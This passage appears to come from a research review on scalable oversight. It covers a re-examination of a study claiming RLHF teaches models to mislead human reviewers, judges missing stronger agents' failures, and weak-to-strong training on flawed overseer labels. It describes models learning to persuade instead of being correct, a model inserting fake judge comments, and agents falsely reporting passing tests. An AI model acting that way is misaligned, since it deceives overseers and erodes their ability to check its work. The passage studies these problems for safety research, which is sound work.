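*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the training. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. Because of these faults, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it could still earn a higher score by arguing persuasively.

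Wen's team replied that they withheld the information deliberately, because real reviewers also work with limited information. But the paper never mentions this choice, and withholding the information undermines the claim to have studied ordinary RLHF. ICLR Blogposts treat both faults as bugs.

The re-examination then corrected one of the three experiments, the one that used stories and the general reward model. Both models received the full story, and the language model was the newer Llama 3.1, which had to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. Reward rose with accuracy, so there was no sign that the language model had learned to exploit the reward model.

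The re-examination attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing text. Yet when the researchers removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that something else they had changed, perhaps the model itself, also mattered.

They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers or rerun the other two experiments. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault because the training program cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that reviewers struggled to read.

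The measurements on people still show that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the later models on the same questions, so training can raise the false acceptance rate of human overseers who haven't changed. There is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF does this on the story task, and the programming result is still unresolved. The study by Kenton and colleagues supports the general mechanism, because their model learned to insert fake comments from the judge while its accuracy fell. But their judge was a language model, so it remains unknown how often normal training misleads people.

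The faulty experiment also illustrates a risk that doesn't depend on the dispute. A reward model without access to the story can't reward accuracy, so training against it can only favour qualities it can detect, such as fluent argument. Before training on an overseer's verdicts, a team should therefore check that the overseer has the information it needs to recognise a right answer.

### Harder to see, or only new?

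The judges in Li's study may have passed more of the better agents' failures because those failures are harder to see. A weak agent's bad patch may not run, while a strong agent's may fix the described fault but fail in a rare case. A judge that can't work out the rare case would still miss the failure after practice, so this would be a capability gap.

The failures may instead be new to the judges. A judge that learned about bad patches from older, clumsier agents may look for signs of clumsiness that better agents don't leave. Practice would teach the judge what to look for, so its errors would be due to distribution mismatch.

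Li's data can't separate these explanations, because newer models also tend to be better. Nobody outside the companies that built the judges knows which agents' patches the judges were trained on, and no judge practised on any agent's patches during the study. Earlier results are mixed. Singh and colleagues' maths judges improved after retraining on newer models' answers, so part of their error came from unfamiliarity. But in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, judges did worse when a stronger model wrote the planted errors, probably because those errors were harder to spot.

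The existing verdicts could give a hint without any new ones, because some older agents are more capable than newer ones. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, resolved just under 70% of the issues, and Devstral Small, from December 2025, resolved 54%. If the judges pass more of Opus's failures than Devstral's on the same issues, ability probably matters more than release date, though release date is a poor guide to what a judge has seen.

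A better answer needs an experiment similar to the four-cell design. The team picks a weak agent and a strong one and divides the issues into a practice set and a test set. One copy of the judge practises on the weak agent's patches and is told the correct verdict after each, a second copy does the same with the strong agent's patches, and a third gets no practice. All three then judge both agents' patches on the test issues. The table counts only test issues that both agents failed, so that the agents are compared on the same issues. Its figures are hypothetical false acceptance rates.

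| Judge | Weak agent's failures | Strong agent's failures, if only new | Strong agent's failures, if harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| Practice on the weak agent | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Practice on the strong agent | 40% | 40% | 62% |

Practice on the strong agent's patches removes the whole difference between the agents if the strong agent's failures are only unfamiliar, but leaves most of it if they are harder to see. The copy that practised on the weak agent's patches shows how much practice at judging patches helps in general. A real result would probably fall between the last two columns. With 200 failed patches from each agent, each rate would have a margin of error of about ±7 points.

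The team also has to measure how often the judge accepts correct patches, in case practice has only made it stricter. If a difference remains, the team can give a more capable judge the same practice to see whether skill would remove it. Engineers should also review the disputed patches in case the tests are wrong.

The same experiment would work with the human reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study. One group could practise with feedback on the trained model's answers, and another on answers from before the training. A third group should get more time instead of practice. Reviewers of the story answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so some of their errors may have come from haste.

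## Training a stronger model on an overseer's labels

A wrong verdict in training data can change how a model behaves, whereas in an audit it makes one figure less accurate. The model may copy the mistake, or it may already be capable enough to do better than the overseer. Researchers study this with weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model, called the student, learns from the labels of a less capable overseer.

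### How much of the gap the student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people and large ones as stand-ins for future systems that people can't reliably judge. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new cases. They then trained a large model on those labels and, for comparison, another copy of the large model on correct ones. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

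recovered share = (student's accuracy − overseer's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − overseer's accuracy).

In one test, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points, or 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the stronger model trained on correct labels. This share is negative when the stronger model does worse than its overseer.

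On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The students agreed with their overseers more often than the overseers were right, so they must have copied some of the overseers' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer. An extra training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels, reduced the copying further. With the weakest overseer and the strongest student, this term raised the typical recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

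Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than these students were at imitating small models. To test an extreme case, they wrote the overseer's label into each question, so the student only had to repeat it. The recovered share fell from about 20% to almost nothing, and the confidence term raised it to only about 5%.

### Random errors and consistent ones

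Suppose two overseers, A and B, each label 1,000 of an agent's runs and get 200 wrong. A's errors are random, while B's all come from approving the 200 runs in which the agent falsely reports that its tests passed.

A rejected about 160 of those 200 runs, so a student that can recognise a false report learns to reject them. B passed all 200, so a student that follows B's labels learns to pass them. With enough labels, A's student can approach 100% accuracy, while B's student stays at 80% however many more runs B labels. Random errors average out as long as the overseer is right more than half the time on each kind of case.

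They still waste labels. By a formula in Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, a pass-or-fail label with a 20% chance of random error carries about 28% as much information as a correct one, so 1,000 of them are worth about 280 correct labels. The paper models a student's error as

error = α / (*n*<sub>correct</sub> + λ*n*<sub>weak</sub>)<sup>β</sup> + δ / (1 + γ*n*<sub>correct</sub>)<sup>ρ</sup> + ε.

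The first term is the error from having too few examples. Both correct and weak labels reduce it, and each weak label counts as λ of a correct one. The second term comes from the overseer's consistent errors, and only correct labels reduce it. The last term, ε, is error that no labels can remove. The other Greek letters are constants that depend on the task.

Burns and colleagues used science questions to compare random errors with errors that the stronger model, the student, could reproduce. When they flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also built an overseer from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce all of the overseer's mistakes. A student trained on that overseer's labels was hardly more accurate than the overseer.

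Real consistent errors can also contain useful information. Xu and colleagues had BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, label three sets of images. They then compared students trained on those labels with students trained on labels that had random errors at the same rate. The table shows the difference in the students' area under the ROC curve, then the effect of adding BiomedCLIP's labels to expert ones.

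| Images | Effect of BiomedCLIP's errors compared with random ones | Expert labels beyond which its labels did harm | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | −0.09 to −0.11 | about 100 | −0.10 |
| Skin lesions | −0.08 to −0.20 | 20 to 50 | −0.14 |
| Chest X-rays | +0.03 to +0.04 | 250 to 500 | −0.08 |

BiomedCLIP could only roughly separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, but this gave the student information about many of the 15 labels at once. Random errors removed that information.

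Using a larger student didn't overcome the consistent errors. On the tissue slides, the researchers tried six students with 8 to 89 million parameters, and all of them scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when most of the labels were weak. Xu and colleagues suggest adding weak labels only if the overseer does better on a few expert-labelled cases than a student trained on expert labels alone. This rule correctly predicted whether the weak labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons.

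In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) prove for a simplified linear model that training on a consistently biased overseer's labels leaves an error that more labels can't remove. They also tried having the stronger model correct the labels before training on them. They asked a small model to answer questions like a pirate, and it named the wrong actor as the star of an old western. GPT-3.5, shown several of the small model's answers as examples, kept the pirate style but named the right actor. Such correction works when the stronger model already knows the facts and needs the overseer only to show what kind of answer is wanted.

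Correcting the labels may not work completely, because the stronger model can misread what the examples are meant to teach. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, corrected labels also leave some error. They describe a procedure that would remove this error but consider the procedure impractical for real tasks.

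Whether an error is consistent also depends on what information the student has. Suppose a tired reviewer passes every run after five o'clock. A student that isn't given the review times can't learn this rule, so the errors are effectively random to it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves the general result that students that learn linearly inherit only the part of an overseer's error that they can represent. In one example, the overseers' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Choosing the most accurate overseer may therefore not produce the best student.

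Lack of skill and unfamiliarity can each produce random or consistent errors. An overseer who can't follow a proof may guess, or may pass every confidently written proof. An overseer facing unfamiliar cases may also guess, but the people and judges in earlier sections often applied an old rule to new cases, such as treating the more readable text as the human one. A student model can easily learn rules like that. The judge in Im's customer-service study would be a risky teacher because its errors were so consistent.

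### When the overseer is unfamiliar with the cases

Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when a weak overseer is also unfamiliar with what it labels. AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with one of 19 types of corruption, such as blur, fog or random noise. On uncorrupted photographs, a stronger student trained on AlexNet's labels recovered 74% of the gap. On 11 of the 19 corruption types, the student did worse than AlexNet.

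That count averages two versions of the experiment. The student did worse on 6 types with the standard AlexNet and on 14 with copies whose final layer the researchers had retrained. The table shows accuracy on five types in the second version.

| Corruption | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered colour saturation | 44.3% | 47.7% | 60.1% |
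| JPEG compression | 35.7% | 35.0% | 53.2% |
| Zoom blur | 16.0% | 14.7% | 40.6% |
| Glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 3.9% | 40.1% |

The student's accuracy was never more than two points below AlexNet's, but it was 24 points lower on glass blur and 36 points lower on Gaussian noise than it would have been with correct labels.

On the noisiest images, more than 90% of AlexNet's labels were wrong, so the student had very little to learn from. The experiment therefore shows the effect of very poor labels, but not whether poor labels from an unfamiliar overseer do more harm than equally poor labels from an unskilled one. Researchers could test this by training a new student on labels from a weaker model that is familiar with the corrupted images and labels them as accurately as AlexNet. They could also train AlexNet on corrupted images and then train another student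 on its improved labels, which would show how much of the harm to the student can be prevented by making the overseer familiar with the images.

### Learning which overseer to trust

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several overseers and learns how much weight to give each, without any correct labels for the new cases.

1. The team trains several weak overseers on familiar cases. In the main tests there were three, which differed only in the random numbers that started their training.
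2. Each overseer labels all the new cases.
3. The student trains only on cases where all the overseers agree, with equal weight on each. This takes the first 10 to 50% of training.
4. The student then trains on all the cases, using a weighted average of the overseers' labels. After each batch, the program adjusts both the student and the weights to bring the student's answers closer to the average.

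Suppose that after step 3, the student agrees with overseer A on 70% of cases and with B and C on 50% each. The program gives A more weight, the student's labels move closer to A's, and A's weight rises again. Without step 3, the program could give more weight to whichever overseer happened to resemble the untrained student.

The researchers tried RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new camera sites, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. AlexNet was again the overseer.

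| Accuracy | Wildlife | Tissue slides | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 43.8% | 66.9% | 26.2% |
| Student, one overseer | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% |
| Student, three overseers with equal weights | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% |
| Student, RAVEN with three overseers | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% |
| Student, correct labels | 94.8% | 97.9% | 59.7% |

On average, students recovered 1.8% of the gap with one overseer, 10.4% with three equally weighted overseers and 16.1% with RAVEN. The paper describes the increase from 10.4% to 16.1% as a 55% improvement, but it amounts to only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Students trained with RAVEN still got 48% of the cases wrong, compared with 16% for students trained on correct labels.

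More than half of the gain over a single overseer came from using three. Starting with the cases the overseers agreed on added almost nothing by itself, but it helped somewhat when combined with learned weights.

RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the overseer that was most accurate on the new cases. This is useful because a test on familiar images could hardly have identified that overseer: the overseers' accuracies were within about 2 points of each other on those images, but varied much more on the new camera sites. However, a student that learned only from the best overseer recovered 15.0% of the gap, nearly as much as a student trained with RAVEN. A team that can get enough reference verdicts to find its best overseer may not need the more complicated method.

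### What the text and preference tests add

Jeon and colleagues also tested language models. In one test, overseers learned to rate product reviews by some customers and then labelled reviews by others. In another, they learned from an Indian medical exam and then labelled questions from an American one. In one preference test, they learned which responses people found more helpful and then chose the more harmless ones. In another, they learned to compare summaries and then chose the more human-sounding responses.

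| Test | Overseer | Student, one overseer | Student, RAVEN | Student, correct labels | Share recovered with RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters) | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 75% |
| Medical exams (7-billion-parameter student) | 25.7% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.6% | 43% |
| Medical exams (70-billion-parameter student) | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 19% |
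| Helpful to harmless | 59.8% | 61.4% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Summaries to human-sounding | 57.5% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 83.0% | 50% |

The preference figures show how often GPT-4o preferred a model's responses to those from before the preference training.

A student model can recover a large share of its gap while improving very little. The smaller student on the medical questions recovered 43% of its gap by gaining 0.8 points, because training on correct labels would have added only 1.9. If each question had four options, its overseer's accuracy of 25.7% would be close to guessing.

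These tests don't show how much harm unfamiliarity does, because the unfamiliar versions had more training data. With RAVEN, the Llama student in the review test recovered 75% of the gap on unfamiliar reviewers and 44% on familiar ones. Jeon and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the unfamiliar test having more training cases. The unfamiliar version of the harmlessness test also had three times as many cases as the familiar one. With one overseer, students recovered 22% in the unfamiliar version and 23% in the familiar one, but the extra data could have hidden a larger loss.

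In the main image tests, students with one overseer recovered 61% on familiar images and 1.8% on unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of that difference. The familiar images were everyday photographs, while the unfamiliar ones were wildlife, tissue and satellite images, and some of those tasks may be harder to teach with poor labels. The corrupted photographs are better evidence because they show the same kinds of object as the originals.

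Overseers that differ only by random numbers are also a poor substitute for a group of people, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. When they used three types of model, or overseers trained on different camera sites, hospitals or periods, RAVEN recovered about 10% of the gap on average, which was still more than the other methods recovered. But human annotators may also share schooling, instructions or a misconception, and none of these tests was designed to measure how such shared influences affect the results.

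### When all the overseers share a blind spot

RAVEN starts training on cases where the overseers agree, which removes many random errors but can raise the proportion of shared ones. Suppose three overseers label 1,000 runs. All three pass the 100 bad runs that contain a false test report, and each makes independent errors on 15% of the other 900.

All three overseers are right on about 553 of those 900 runs and wrong on about 3, so the agreed set has about 656 runs, including all 100 with false reports. Selecting for agreement lowers the share of wrong labels from 23.5% for a single overseer to about 16%, but raises the share of runs with false reports from 10% to 15%. Nearly all the remaining wrong labels train the stronger model to make the same mistake.

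Learned weights can't help with those runs, just as weighted votes can't correct an error that a whole panel shares. Learned weights can even make things worse if two of three overseers share a mistake, since a student that starts from the average is likely to agree with those two. The researchers' explanation of why RAVEN finds the best overseer assumes the average of the overseers' labels resembles the best overseer's labels.

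The amount by which overseers disagree doesn't show the size of an error they share. Suppose two overseers score a run 7 and 5. If the right score is 6, one is a point too high and the other a point too low. If the right score is 3, they are 4 and 2 points too high. They disagree by 2 points in both cases. Li and Cai prove that even with unlimited unlabelled cases, it may be impossible to tell which overseer a student should learn from, or whether the student will do better than the overseers.

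A few reference verdicts can settle this, as long as the sample includes cases where the overseers agree. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of verdicts needed to choose the weights depends on the number of overseers and how their labels differ, not on the student's complexity.

Wrong labels are most dangerous when overseers are confident in them. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that such labels can destabilise a student's training under a distribution shift. Keeping only confident labels is therefore not a safe alternative to keeping only unanimous ones.

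### Training only on cases the overseer can judge

A team can instead discard the cases its overseer judges badly, train the student on the rest, and hope it learns a rule that also works on the discarded cases. The student then isn't trained on the overseer's mistakes in those cases, but it gets no direct guidance on them either.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this with reward models on 69 changes of task. Some models generalized well. One trained to judge answers to Python programming problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual pattern puzzles, got 75% of much harder ones right, where guessing would get 50%.

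Other tests included cues that favored the wrong response. One instruction asked for an animal that barks and prohibited capital letters, but mentioned a $100 reward for using them. Models trained on ordinary instructions often chose the answer that violated the instruction. They had evidently learned something that usually accompanies following instructions, such as a preference for text that resembles what people write online. Larger models did better on the broad changes of task but not, on average, on these more targeted tests.

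Clymer and colleagues then compared seven ways of training or prompting the models on 15 difficult changes. Even the best one scored near or below chance on 6 of them. The researchers had picked these 15 partly because ordinary training failed on them, so the failure rate would be lower on typical changes. But a team that can't judge the new cases has no way to tell whether its own change is typical.

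Later studies disagree about how well training on easy cases prepares a model for hard ones. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), some researchers found easy examples almost as good as hard ones, while others found that they hardly helped. Burns and colleagues had seen both outcomes. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range, but models trained on easy chess puzzles were no better at the hardest ones than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

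A change in form may be a bigger obstacle than a change in difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly all training methods improved performance on harder problems of the same form, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. A two-stage training programme did help considerably.

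An overseer who lacks skill can often still label easy cases, so the team needs the stronger model to generalize from those to hard ones. An overseer who is unfamiliar with new cases can label only the old kinds, so the model must generalize to a different kind of case. The Python result shows that this can work, but the representation results suggest that it is risky. If practice would make the overseer familiar with the new cases, having the overseer practise and then label some of them is safer than relying on the model to generalize.

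*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether teams can rely on transfer for open-ended research tasks that people can't judge reliably. It argues that good performance on tasks such as writing is weak evidence of such transfer, because people can judge writing well enough to train a model on it directly. A team can test transfer with a version of sandwiching in which experts score the student but their verdicts aren't used to train it. For tasks that even experts can't judge, the team would have to rely on students' results on the most similar tasks that experts can judge.
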